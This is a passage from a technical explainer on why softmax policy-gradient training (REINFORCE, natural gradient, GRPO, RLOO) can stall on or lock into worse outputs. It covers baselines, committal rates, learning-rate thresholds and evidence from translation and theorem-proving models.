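The exponent of 1.5 follows from the softmax. The pushes in each state sum to zero, so after a uniform start the three logits also sum to zero. By the third stage, the logits for continuing and stopping are both about −½ ln T, so the logit for gambling is about ln T. The logit for continuing is therefore about 1.5 ln T below the logit for gambling, which makes the ratio of their probabilities about 1/T^1.5.

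The delay is raised to the power of 1.5 every two states. Ignoring constants, a delay of 1,000 updates becomes about 32,000 two states later, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. Since the length of the chain is proportional to the effective horizon, Li and colleagues conclude that the policy can need at least

(1/η) · S^(2^(k/(1 − γ)))

updates, up to a constant factor, to bring the average shortfall over all states down to 0.07. Here k is a positive constant. The exponent of S itself grows exponentially with the effective horizon, so the growth is faster than the "exponential" in the paper's title.

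A uniform start protects the best output in a bandit, where that output always has the highest advantage, but it gives no such protection in the chain. Continuing is the best action there but has the lowest advantage at first, so the policy spends a long time learning to avoid it before learning to choose it.

Li and colleagues built this MDP to be as difficult as possible, so the result doesn't predict how long an ordinary task will take. Their theorem also requires a very large number of states, at least a constant times (1 − γ)^−6. For an effective horizon of 25, that is about 240 million times the constant, though the chain would have fewer than five states. But tasks with many steps often have the same problem, a first step that helps only after the policy has learned the later ones.

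The natural gradient avoids the explosion. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) updates to get within ε of the best value, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), two widely used methods related to the natural gradient. But both bounds assume exact gradients, while PPO and TRPO estimate gradients from samples.

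### When shared parameters make the failure permanent

All the delays so far end because every output has its own logit. As the worse outputs disappear, they stop slowing the best one's growth. If outputs share parameters, an update that makes a bad output less likely can also lower the best output's logit.

In the simplest model of sharing, each output a has a short list of features x(a) and a score θ · x(a), where the parameters θ are the same for all outputs. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A push on output j changes the score of output i by the push times x(i) · x(j), the overlap between their features. In the tabular case this overlap is zero for any two different outputs.

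Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, study four outputs with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6, each described by two features. They trained policies from the same starting parameters under three assignments of features:

| Features of the outputs worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Ordinary gradient ends at | Natural gradient ends at |
| --- | --- | --- |
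| (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 8 | 9 |
| (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 9 | 8 |

In the second row, the features of the 9 and 8 outputs point in opposite directions. Suppose θ is (0, 3), which gives the 8 output a probability of 91%, the 7 and 6 outputs 4.5% each, and the 9 output about 0.01%. The average reward is 7.86, so the 8 and 9 outputs both get a positive push, but it is 0.123 for the 8 output and only 0.00013 for the 9 output. The second parameter therefore rises by about 0.123 times the learning rate. This raises the 8 output's score and lowers the 9 output's score by twice as much, even though the 9 output has the highest advantage.

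In a tabular softmax, the 9 output would start to gain probability once the 7 and 6 outputs had nearly gone. Here its probability shrinks much faster, roughly as the cube of theirs, because each update that favours the 8 output also disfavours the 9 output. More training only moves the policy closer to always choosing the 8 output.

Mei and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient reaches the best output from any start if the features meet two conditions. First, each output's feature vector must have a larger dot product with itself than with any other output's, so x(i) · x(i) > x(i) · x(j). Second, some setting of the parameters must give scores that rank all the outputs in the same order as their rewards, though the scores can be far from the rewards.

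All three assignments meet the first condition. In the first row, setting θ to (−1, −1) gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, which is the correct order. No θ gives the correct order in the second row. Ranking the 9 output above the 8 output requires the second parameter to be negative, and ranking the 7 output above the 6 output requires the first to be negative. But then the 8 output has a negative score and the 7 output has a positive one, so those two are in the wrong order. A tabular softmax always meets both conditions, since its logits can equal the rewards.

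The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so if they fail, training may get stuck but doesn't have to. Mei and colleagues give an example with six outputs where no setting of the parameters produces the right order, yet the ordinary gradient reached the best output in their run.

Approximation error, which measures how far the best linear fit is from the true rewards, is a poor guide to whether the ordinary gradient converges to the best output, although researchers had usually judged features by it. The first two rows have nearly the same error, 14.2 and 14.3, but opposite outcomes for the ordinary gradient. In another example, with rewards of 4, 2 and −2, the error is zero because the features can represent the rewards exactly, but they violate the overlap condition, and from one starting point the ordinary gradient never converges to the best output. *Rethinking The Global Convergence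 Of Softmax Policy Gradient With Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) finds that approximation error is also irrelevant to convergence in bandits with sampled gradients.

The natural gradient has a different condition. It reaches the best output from every start if and only if a least-squares fit to the rewards ranks that output first, because every update adds the fitted values to the scores. In the second row, the fitted values are 4, −2, −1 and 2. The fit is far off for the 8 output but ranks the 9 output first, so the natural gradient succeeds. In the third row, the fitted values are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so every update favours the 8 output and the policy converges to it.

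Removing the probability factor therefore doesn't make training safe when outputs share parameters, and it can cause a failure that the ordinary gradient avoids. These results cover a single decision with fixed features. Mei and colleagues leave neural networks, whose features change during training, for future work.

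## What sampling noise adds

With exact gradients, the rewards, the starting policy and the learning rate determine the course of training. Sampled gradients match exact ones only on average. Each update depends on which output the policy sampled, and it changes the probabilities for the next sample, so chance in a few early samples can determine which output becomes most probable.

### Large pushes that come rarely

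For a single rollout y with reward r, REINFORCE changes each logit θ(a) by η(r − b)(1{y = a} − π(a)). *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* measures the size of this update by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Apart from the common factor η(r − b), the sampled output contributes (1 − π(y))² to the sum and every other output contributes π(a)², which gives

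‖Δθ‖ = η|r − b| · √(1 − 2π(y) + Σ_a π(a)²)

Suppose the policy gives the best output a probability of 1%, a rival 98% and the worst output 1%. The gradient of the sampled output's log-probability with respect to the logits has length 1.39 if the policy samples the best output and 0.024 if it samples the rival. For the same score r − b, sampling the best output therefore moves the logits 57 times as far. But the policy has a 37% chance of never sampling the best output in 100 draws.

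Luck can also undo the protection of an even start. Take rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and let the two good outputs start at 1% each. Under exact gradients with small steps, the best output gets the larger push and stays ahead. With one rollout per update, the policy is just as likely to sample the 0.9 output first. At a learning rate of 0.4, with the average reward as the baseline, that one draw makes the 0.9 output 1.37 times as likely as the best one. The best output's advantage is only 1.13 times as large, so the average update now favours the 0.9 output. (A lucky draw of the best output can equally rescue a bad start.)

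### How a low baseline commits the policy

The baseline affects how strongly the policy reacts to such luck. Chung and colleagues studied this mainly with the natural gradient, whose sampled version changes only the logit of the sampled output y:

Δθ(y) = η(r − b)/π(y)

Dividing by π(y) makes up for how rarely y is sampled, so the average push doesn't depend on y's probability. If r is above b, the update makes y more likely, even if y is a poor output. Most updates are committal in this way when the baseline is low, whereas a high baseline makes most updates lower the probability of the sampled output.

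Chung and colleagues separated this effect from noise reduction by comparing two baselines that give the update the same variance. The variance is quadratic in the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance baseline b* give equally noisy updates. They ran 15 policies with each baseline, choosing among three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. With b* − 1/2, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the 0.7 output. With b* + 1/2, all 15 ended at the best output, though convergence can be slower.

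For this update, b* is an average of the rewards weighted by 1/π(a), and it starts at about 0.98. The lower baseline therefore starts at 0.48, so drawing the output with reward 0.7 makes that output more likely. The higher baseline starts at 1.48, which exceeds every reward, so each draw makes the sampled output less likely.

Some runs with b* itself also settled on the 0.7 output. When the worst output becomes much rarer than the best, the worst output's large weight pulls b* towards 0, and draws of the 0.7 output become committal. Chung and colleagues prove that the policy can converge to a worse output in this bandit with b*, while a baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads to the best output with probability 1, despite its higher variance. With such a baseline, drawing the best output raises its logit, and drawing any other output lowers that output's logit. Every update therefore helps the best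 output, but choosing the baseline requires knowing the top two rewards approximately.

The pattern also appeared in a task with many steps, a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The two rooms next to the start contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contained one worth 1. With lower baselines, the policy became deterministic sooner and tended to settle on a lower reward. With a baseline one unit below b*, it ended up reaching no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher rewards but left the policy too random to converge fully to the best route.

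### When bad luck lasts forever

In a bandit with only two outputs, exact gradients always make the better one more likely, but sampled gradients may not. Chung and colleagues gave the outputs rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline to −1, so even the worse output had a reward minus baseline of +1. They trained 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share that converged to the worse output rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

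More training can't be relied on to free these policies. Let p be the probability of the good output and θ the parameter behind it, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Under the sampled natural gradient, each draw of the bad output lowers θ by η|b|/(1 − p), which is at least η|b|. After t bad draws in a row, p is therefore at most exp(θ₀ − η|b|t), where θ₀ is the starting value. The probability of never sampling the good output is

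(1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

where p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on are the values of p along this unbroken run of bad draws. Such a product stays above zero if the sum of the p's is finite. Here they shrink at least geometrically, so their sum is finite, and an infinite run of bad choices has a positive probability.

Chung and colleagues derive a lower bound of 31% on that probability when the good output starts at 10%, the learning rate is 0.1 and the baseline is −1. By contrast, a policy that stayed fixed at 10% would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the good output in 200 draws. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this bandit, because both possible updates then raise θ.

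The lock-in also depends on sampling from the same policy that the updates change. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient converges with any bounded baseline if the samples come from a separate distribution that gives every output enough probability, and if the update corrects for the difference between that distribution and the policy. The minimum probability can shrink during training, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. With a million possible outputs, the minimum is at most one in a million, and the number of updates the guarantee needs grows with the inverse square of that minimum.

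### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this argument into a test for any method that samples from its own policy. Imagine that the policy samples the same output a at every step, and let q(t) be the probability left for all other outputs after t updates. The committal rate κ measures how quickly q(t) shrinks:

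κ(a) = sup{α ≥ 0 : limsup_{t→∞} t^α · q(t) < ∞}

For example, κ is 2 if q(t) shrinks like 1/t² and infinite if it shrinks exponentially. According to the theorem, a method can reach the best output with probability 1 only if κ(a) is at most 1 for every worse output a.

The limit of 1 comes from the same kind of infinite product. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so a policy whose q(t) shrinks that slowly will eventually sample something else. If t is raised to any power above 1, the sum is finite, so the policy may never sample anything else.

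Without a baseline, and with positive rewards, each draw of a under the natural gradient adds at least ηr(a) to its logit. This makes q(t) shrink exponentially. Under the ordinary gradient, the increase is ηr(a)(1 − π(a)), which vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic. With two outputs, 1/q then grows by about 2ηr(a) per update, so

q(t) ≈ 1/(2ηr(a)t)

and the committal rate is exactly 1. The table sets these rates beside the results for exact gradients.

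| Method | Shortfall with exact gradients | Committal rate without a baseline | Result with sampled gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gradient | Shrinks as 1/t | 1 | Converges to the best output |
| Natural gradient | Shrinks exponentially | Infinite | Can lock onto any output |
| Gradient divided by its length | Shrinks exponentially | Infinite | Can lock onto any output |

Sampling reverses the ranking of the methods. The natural gradient escapes a plateau fastest when the gradient is exact, because it doesn't scale down a rare output's update by that output's low probability. With samples, the average update is the same, but it comes from rare, very large updates. If the policy stops sampling an output, it never receives that output's updates.

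Mei and colleagues also prove a trade-off for methods that never do better by sampling something other than the best output. If such a method commits equally fast to the best output and to at least one worse one, either it reaches the best output with probability 1 at a rate no better than 1/t, or it can converge faster but sometimes converges to the wrong output. Avoiding this trade-off requires information that separates good outputs from bad ones, such as a baseline between the top two rewards.

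A low committal rate doesn't guarantee success. A method that never changes the policy has a committal rate of 0. So does the natural gradient with a baseline above every reward, which keeps changing the policy and never settles on one. The theory also assumes that an output gets the same reward every time.

One way to deal with lock-in is to train several policies independently and keep the best. At the 22% failure rate seen in the worst of the two-output experiments, four runs would all fail about 0.2% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that lock-in explains why the results of PPO and TRPO vary so much across random seeds. The evidence is indirect, because PPO and TRPO usually subtract a baseline, which the natural-gradient calculation omits.

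### Why a value baseline repairs the natural gradient

If the baseline is the policy's current average reward J, which researchers call the value baseline, the natural gradient no longer locks in. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2022) proves this by looking at the score of a dominant output a:

r(a) − J = Σ_{a'} π(a')(r(a) − r(a'))

With rewards between 0 and 1, this is at most 1 − π(a), the probability left for the other outputs. As π(a) grows, another draw of a can add less to its logit. Repeated draws now raise the logit in proportion to ln t instead of t, which lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. The policy therefore keeps sampling other outputs. Once better outputs have raised J above r(a), each further draw of a lowers π(a).

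The value baseline fixes the problem by changing how strongly the policy responds to repeated draws of the same output. Variance doesn't explain the fix, because the variance of the natural gradient grows without limit as some output's probability approaches zero, with or without the baseline.

The proof assumes that the exact value of J is available, but in practice it has to be estimated. For noisy rewards, the proof also uses a learning rate proportional to π(y)|r(y) − J|. The factor π(y) cancels the natural gradient's division by π(y), so an output's average push is again proportional to its probability.

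Even with this guarantee, the policy can take a very long time to reach the best output. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* reports a simulation with 20 outputs and very noisy rewards. The best output had an average reward of about 0.97, but the policy started with 88% of its probability on another output, whose average reward was 0.95. The policy stayed near that output for about eight million updates before it moved to the best one.

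For the ordinary gradient, a baseline can even slow the escape. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained policies with ten outputs, in which the best output started with a probability of 2% or 3%. Subtracting the average of all past rewards gave worse results than using no baseline. They explain that the policy mostly sampled a rival, so the baseline was close to the rival's reward, and the best output's reward was only a little above zero after the subtraction. This can't be the whole explanation, because without a baseline the best output's logit rises more when the policy samples it but also falls each time the policy samples a rival with a positive reward. For a given policy, the average update is the same with or without a baseline, so the difference must come from the noise.

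### The ordinary sampled gradient at any learning rate

The ordinary gradient's committal rate of 1 lies exactly on the boundary, so the theorem doesn't rule out convergence but doesn't prove it either. Mei and colleagues proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that it reaches the best output almost surely (with probability 1) if the learning rate is small enough. For rewards between −1 and 1, their rate is

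η = Δ²/(40K^1.5)

where K is the number of outputs and Δ, in this formula only, is the smallest gap between any two rewards. The key step is that the noise shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic, so the learning rate doesn't have to shrink over time. But the rate itself is tiny. For the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.00005. The exact gradient took 7,600 updates from the bad start at a rate of 0.4, and would need about 63 million at this one.

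In *Small steps no more*, Mei and colleagues removed the limit on the learning rate, as long as no two outputs have the same average reward. Their proof first shows that the policy must sample at least two outputs infinitely often, because the factor 1 − π(a) slows its convergence to any single output.

Suppose the policy samples the best output only finitely often. Its logit stays finite, because it receives finitely many large updates and the small ones have a finite total. Among the outputs that keep appearing, the worst eventually has a lower reward than the policy's average, so its logit can't rise without limit. This contradicts the fact that an output the policy samples infinitely often must at times become arbitrarily more likely than one it samples only finitely often. The best output therefore keeps appearing, and the policy stops sampling the worse ones in order, starting with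 the worst.

Mei and colleagues also tested four outputs with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, starting from a uniform policy, with ten runs of a million updates at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the best output. At a rate of 100, one run ended stuck on a worse output, and at 1,000, three did. The successful runs at the highest rates finished much closer to the best average reward than the runs at lower rates.

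The formula for q(t) explains why large rates are risky in a finite run. Suppose a policy with two outputs has sampled only the worse one, with a positive reward r(2), for the first t₀ updates. With no baseline, the chance that it still hasn't sampled the better one by update T is roughly

(t₀/T)^(1/(2ηr(2)))

If r(2) is 0.5, the chance of remaining stuck from update 1,000 to update one million is about 10⁻³⁰ at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 50% at a learning rate of 10. Both chances tend to zero as T grows, as the theorem requires, but only the smaller rate makes escape likely within a million updates.

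### Regret and the learning-rate threshold

Regret captures what almost-sure convergence leaves out, which is how much reward the policy loses along the way. If J_t is the policy's average reward at update t, its expected regret over a run of T updates is

Regret(T) = E[Σ_{t=1}^{T} (r(1) − J_t)]

If the expected shortfall falls as 1/t, regret grows only as ln T. If a fixed share of runs never leave a worse output, regret grows in proportion to T (linear regret). Polynomial regret lies between these two cases. If the share of runs still stuck at update t falls as 1/t^s, with s between 0 and 1, every run can eventually escape, but regret still grows as T^(1−s).

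In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (2025), Baudry, Johnson and colleagues showed that, for two outputs with rewards between −1 and 1 and a policy that starts at 50–50, regret grows logarithmically if the learning rate is slightly below the reward gap Δ. For a gap of 0.1 and a rate of 0.05, their bound on the total regret after a million updates is about 120, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse output. The highest rate their proof allows for this gap is about a thousand times the rate in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*. They also report a potential problem in that earlier result and give a fix for two outputs.

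Above the threshold, regret can be polynomial. In the hard case that Baudry and colleagues construct, the worse output always pays 0, and the better one pays +1 or −1 with an average of Δ. There is no baseline, so only draws of the better output change the policy. If those draws happen to average −Δ for long enough, the better output becomes so rare that the policy probably won't sample it again before the run ends. About ln T/(2ηΔ) unlucky draws are enough, so a larger learning rate needs a shorter streak. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of such a streak is

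T^(−λ/η), where λ = ½ ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))

For small gaps, λ is almost equal to Δ. With a gap of 0.1 and a million updates, the formula gives a failure rate of about 0.1% at a learning rate of 0.2, and about 25% at a learning rate of 1. Here, chance affects the rewards as well as the choice of output.

The safe learning rate depends on Δ, which the developer usually doesn't know. Baudry and colleagues show that with two outputs, setting the rate to √(ln T / T) keeps regret below a constant times √(T ln T), whatever Δ is. With K outputs, they prove the rate must also shrink at least in proportion to 1/K to guarantee logarithmic regret. They conjecture that the threshold is proportional to Δ/K.

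### Many poor outputs and two good ones

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, found a case that needs a much smaller learning rate. The best output is worth a small amount Δ more than the second best, and many other outputs are worth 1 less than the best. The policy starts out uniform. As the poor outputs lose probability, the two good ones gain it, and noisy rewards soon give one of them a small lead. Its higher probability then makes its updates larger, so the lead grows. By the time the poor outputs have almost gone, the policy has, in Lattimore's words, effectively "picked a winner" at random.

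If the rival wins, the problem reduces to two outputs, and the best one is already very rare. Lattimore proves that regret is linear in this case unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ². For small gaps, Δ² is far below Δ/K, so the threshold Baudry and colleagues conjectured would be too high here.

Linear regret is compatible with almost-sure convergence because the number of poor outputs in Lattimore's construction has to grow with the logarithm of the run's length. For a fixed number of outputs, the theorem covers runs only up to some very large length, and the policy can still recover after that. In any run within that length, a policy with too high a learning rate has a substantial chance of spending most of the run on the rival.

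The proof treats training as a continuous random process. Lattimore believes, but doesn't prove, that this closely approximates the usual step-by-step algorithm, and simulations of that algorithm show the same behaviour. He also suspects that three outputs aren't enough to produce linear regret. If all the worse outputs have the same reward, a learning rate of order Δ/ln T is low enough, which is much less restrictive than Δ².

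For the general case, Lattimore proves that regret is at most of order K ln K · ln T/η if the learning rate is no more than Δ²/(8 ln(2T²)). With a gap of 0.1 and a million updates, that limit is about 0.00004. A rate this low protects the policy from unlucky early samples, but it also slows the recovery of a best output that pretraining has made rare. With exact gradients, two outputs and a gap of 0.1, raising the best output's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 1,350 updates at a learning rate of 0.4 and more than 13 million at 0.00004.

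## What happens in language models

A trainer usually draws only a few rollouts for each prompt, often between 8 and 32. The update can reinforce a rare answer only if that answer appears in the sample.

### Which answers turn up in a group

Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a reward of 1.0 and a probability of 0.001, a middling answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.2, and every other answer has a reward of 0. In a group of 16 rollouts, the best answer appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, and the middling one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%.

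The table lists the possible groups. The pushes are for GRPO, assuming that any group with the middling answer has three copies of it and any group with the best answer has one.

| Answers in the group | Share of groups | Push on best | Push on middling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worthless only | 2.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Middling and worthless | 95.7% | 0 | +0.39 |
| Best, middling and worthless | 1.5% | +0.18 | +0.22 |
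| Best and worthless | 0.06% | +0.24 | 0 |

A group of 16 equally middling answers produces no update, just like a group of 16 worthless ones, because each answer is scored by its difference from the group's mean. Nothing in either group indicates that a better answer exists.

In the most common kind of group, the middling answer makes up a share q of the samples and the rest are worthless. GRPO then gives the middling answer a score of √((1−q)/q). Its reward of 0.5 cancels out, so a perfect reward of 1.0 would give the same update. Even when the best answer appears, the middling one usually gets the larger total push because there are more copies of it.

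Averaged over all groups, RLOO's push is 0.0009 on the best answer and 0.080 on the middling one, a ratio of 89. For GRPO the ratio is about 130. If the worthless 79.9% is spread over very many different answers, the probability-weighted average push under RLOO is about 0.016. The best answer's push is far below this average, so its probability falls from the first update.

The training runs in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* use a reward of this shape: 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the requested format and −1 for anything else. When a group has no correct answers, GRPO gives a positive score to the wrong answers in the requested format. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with graded rewards, and argues that reinforcing failed answers contributes to the policy concentrating too early.

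### Dividing by the standard deviation

Now suppose the middling answer has 99.9% of the probability and the best answer has 0.1%. About 98.4% of groups then contain only the middling answer and produce no update. Nearly all the others contain exactly one copy of the best answer.

Let p be the best answer's probability, Δ the reward gap and G the number of rollouts. In a group with one copy of the best answer, the mean is Δ/G above the middling reward and the standard deviation is Δ√(G−1)/G. GRPO therefore gives the lone success a score of

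(Δ − Δ/G) / (Δ√(G−1)/G) = √(G−1)

With 16 rollouts the score is 3.87, whether the best answer is better by 0.5 or by 0.01. RLOO would give it a score of Δ. (*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* uses a slightly different standard deviation, with G−1 in place of G, which makes the score (G−1)/√G, or 3.75.)

A group with a lone success comes up with a probability of about Gp, and the push on the best answer is its share of the group, 1/G, times its score. The average push is therefore about √(G−1)p, and the middling answer gets the opposite push. The rate equation then gives

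dp/dt ≈ 2√(G−1)·p²

instead of the 2Δp² of RLOO and the exact gradient. This derivation assumes a tabular softmax, one update per batch, no clipping and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. It also needs Gp to be well below 1.

With G = 16 rollouts and the same learning rate, GRPO's growth is about eight times as fast as RLOO's when the reward gap Δ is 0.5, and nearly 400 times as fast when it is 0.01. The escape time is about 1/(2Δp₀) under RLOO and about 1/(2√(G−1)p₀) under GRPO, so a small reward gap no longer prolongs the plateau. GRPO's escape time still depends on p₀, and an answer with a tenth of the initial probability takes ten times as long to escape.

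Quadrupling the group size from 16 rollouts to 64 only doubles the growth per update. The dependence on rarity weakens once groups are large enough to routinely include the best answer. The push toward that answer is then about √p and the escape time about 1/√p₀, but for a probability of 0.001 this would take several thousand rollouts per prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation therefore favours the middling answer early in this example and the best answer later, on the plateau. It also magnifies scoring errors. If 15 identical answers get 0.50 and a sixteenth gets 0.51 by mistake, the sixteenth's normalized score is also 3.87.

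Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue almost the reverse in *R3L*, that failures outweigh rare successes because normalizing against the group's mean dilutes the few positive scores on difficult tasks. But the positive and negative scores balance exactly, with one success scoring +3.87 and 15 failures scoring −0.26 each. Their argument makes more sense for tokens, because lowering the probability of many wrong tokens frees probability that can spread across the whole vocabulary instead of going to the correct answer.

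### Answers made of tokens, with shared parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each answer. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.93, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 in 10³². The model will practically never write it again, so a tabular softmax over complete answers would gain almost nothing from sampling it once.

Training works because an update on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The p in the formulas is therefore better understood as the probability of a family of answers, such as all those that solve the problem by the same method. The network's parameters determine which answers change together, and nobody can work out the grouping from the prompt.

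The same score can also change the log-probabilities of two equally rare answers by different amounts. Suppose two 100-token answers each have a probability of about 0.1%. The first has one token with a probability of 0.001 and is otherwise certain, while the second has a probability of 0.933 at every token. If each step has only one alternative token and its own logits, a small update raises the first answer's log-probability about twice as much as the second's, because updates have little effect on the log-probability of tokens that are already likely.

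*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* gives a first-order formula for how updates spill over from one prompt to another. If training uses answer y to prompt x, with advantage A, the log-probability of answer y′ to prompt x′ changes by approximately

η · A · [∇ ln π(y|x) · ∇ ln π(y′|x′)]

The bracket is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the network's parameters, and it works like the overlap between feature vectors in the linear examples. It can be positive or negative, so learning one problem can help or harm another. The paper calls it "negative interference" when training on some problems makes correct answers to others less likely.

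This spillover matters a great deal because a trainer may use each prompt only once or not at all. The runs in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* lasted 500 steps with a batch size of 64, so they made at most 32,000 visits to a set of about 40,000 problems, or less than one per problem on average. The escape time of a bandit assumes hundreds or thousands of updates on the same choice. In a run like this, a method can get that many updates only by being useful on many different prompts.

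### Early evidence from machine translation

Choshen and colleagues studied a simpler setting before GRPO existed. They simulated a next-token choice, starting from the logits of a trained translation model. The target token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned 0. They averaged the results over 100 starting distributions.

The target became the most likely token within 100,000 updates only if it started second. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. Each token in the simulation has its own logit and the rewards contain no noise, so the delay must come from the softmax, the sampling and the starting policy. The simulation is therefore a direct test of the bandit mechanism, using starting probabilities from a real model. However, it can't separate the average effect of the multiplier from bad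 luck in sampling.

Choshen and colleagues trained a full German–English translation model using BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, as the reward. Training raised the model's BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward gives every output an advantage of zero, so the formula π(a)(r(a) − J) can't explain that gain. The likely cause is committal updates, since the reward is always positive. In the single-token simulation, one update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

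*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also found that policy-gradient training concentrated the output distribution, but it disputes that concentration alone explains the better translations. Its experiments varied this concentration by adjusting the softmax's temperature. All the policy-gradient variants generally increased the probability of the most likely tokens, but the gains in BLEU didn't follow that increase. For example, scaling the rewards improved BLEU without concentrating the distribution any more than the ordinary method did.

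### When the reward hardly varies

The most general theoretical result comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They prove that the gradient for a prompt is small whenever the rewards of the model's answers to it vary little, even if all of those answers are poor. With V for the expected reward on the prompt and σ for the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers,

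‖∇V‖ ≤ 6Lγ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits. The theorem applies to any network that produces its tokens through a softmax, so it doesn't need the tabular assumption.

On a two-answer plateau, σ is about Δ√p. If the gap Δ is 0.5 and the best answer has probability p = 0.1%, σ is only 0.016, although the policy is missing half of the available reward. The bound on the gradient's length is very loose here. For a tabular softmax with one token, the bound is 0.38, while the actual length is 0.0007.

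A plateau of this kind can occur without one dominant answer, because the gradient also vanishes when a model spreads its probability over thousands of different answers that all earn the same low reward. Razin and colleagues consider the vanishing gradient of a near-deterministic policy an unlikely problem for language models, because these models are rarely close to deterministic.

They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. Reinforcement learning barely raised the rewards for those prompts. It also did worse relative to supervised training on the datasets where they were more common.

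That difference between datasets could have other causes, such as a failure to sample good answers. Razin and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration, and reward still rose extremely slowly. The gradient of supervised training need not vanish in these conditions. Of the studies of language models here, this one comes closest to isolating the multiplier, because it links the slow learning to combining a softmax with an average-reward objective. It examines the speed of learning, but not whether a worse answer overtakes a better one.

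Razin and colleagues used Adam, which doesn't remove the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with little variation in reward still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards separately for each prompt, which can offset much of the shrinkage if the prompt's group contains at least two different rewards. The theorem covers the plain reward gradient and PPO, neither of which includes that division.

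### Rank bias in theorem proving

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) directly measured which correct answers GRPO makes more likely. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step, so a wrong proof couldn't earn a reward by luck. Training made one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each.

Andre He and colleagues ranked the 32 attempts at each of the first 800 theorems by their probability under the original model, then checked whether each correct proof had become more or less likely by the end of training. The correct proofs that had been most likely usually gained probability, while the least likely ones almost never did. The researchers call this pattern "rank bias".

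They find the bias towards likely proofs puzzling because the GRPO objective doesn't favour such proofs. Raising a proof's probability by 20% improves the objective equally whether the proof was common or rare, and for a rare proof that 20% is a smaller absolute increase. They conclude that the bias probably comes from the optimizer rather than the objective.

The tabular softmax gives a simple version of this explanation. Suppose the 32 attempts contain 19 copies of one correct proof, one copy of another and 12 different wrong proofs, and that the policy's probabilities match these shares. Each correct proof scores 0.77. The common proof gets a push of 0.46 and the rare one 0.024, while the probability-weighted average is 0.26. Because the rare proof's push is below average, its probability falls, even though the policy sampled it and the checker accepted it.

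The measurements in He et al. fit this mechanism but don't isolate it. Each theorem came up only once in a run of several hundred updates, so most of the change in a proof's probability probably came from training on other theorems. A common proof may have become more likely because it used steps that also worked in proofs of other theorems.

They also reproduced rank bias in a toy problem with 128 actions and a small two-layer network. The problem has no token sequences, so rank bias doesn't depend on them. But the network still shares its parameters across situations, so we don't know how much that sharing contributes to the bias.

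Another experiment supports the idea that common proofs take up most of the update. When He and colleagues made two or three passes over each batch instead of one, the rare proofs gained probability more often. They suggest that the common proofs reach GRPO's clipping limit first, so the later passes act mainly on the rare ones. Those runs also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the penalty alone did little for the rare proofs. A reward that favours unlikely correct proofs reversed the bias.

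After GRPO training, the model did much better than the original on 200 held-out theorems with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred. During the training pass, with 32 attempts per theorem, it solved 7,860 of the 9,600 training theorems, compared with 7,707 for the original model.

### The dispute over pass@k

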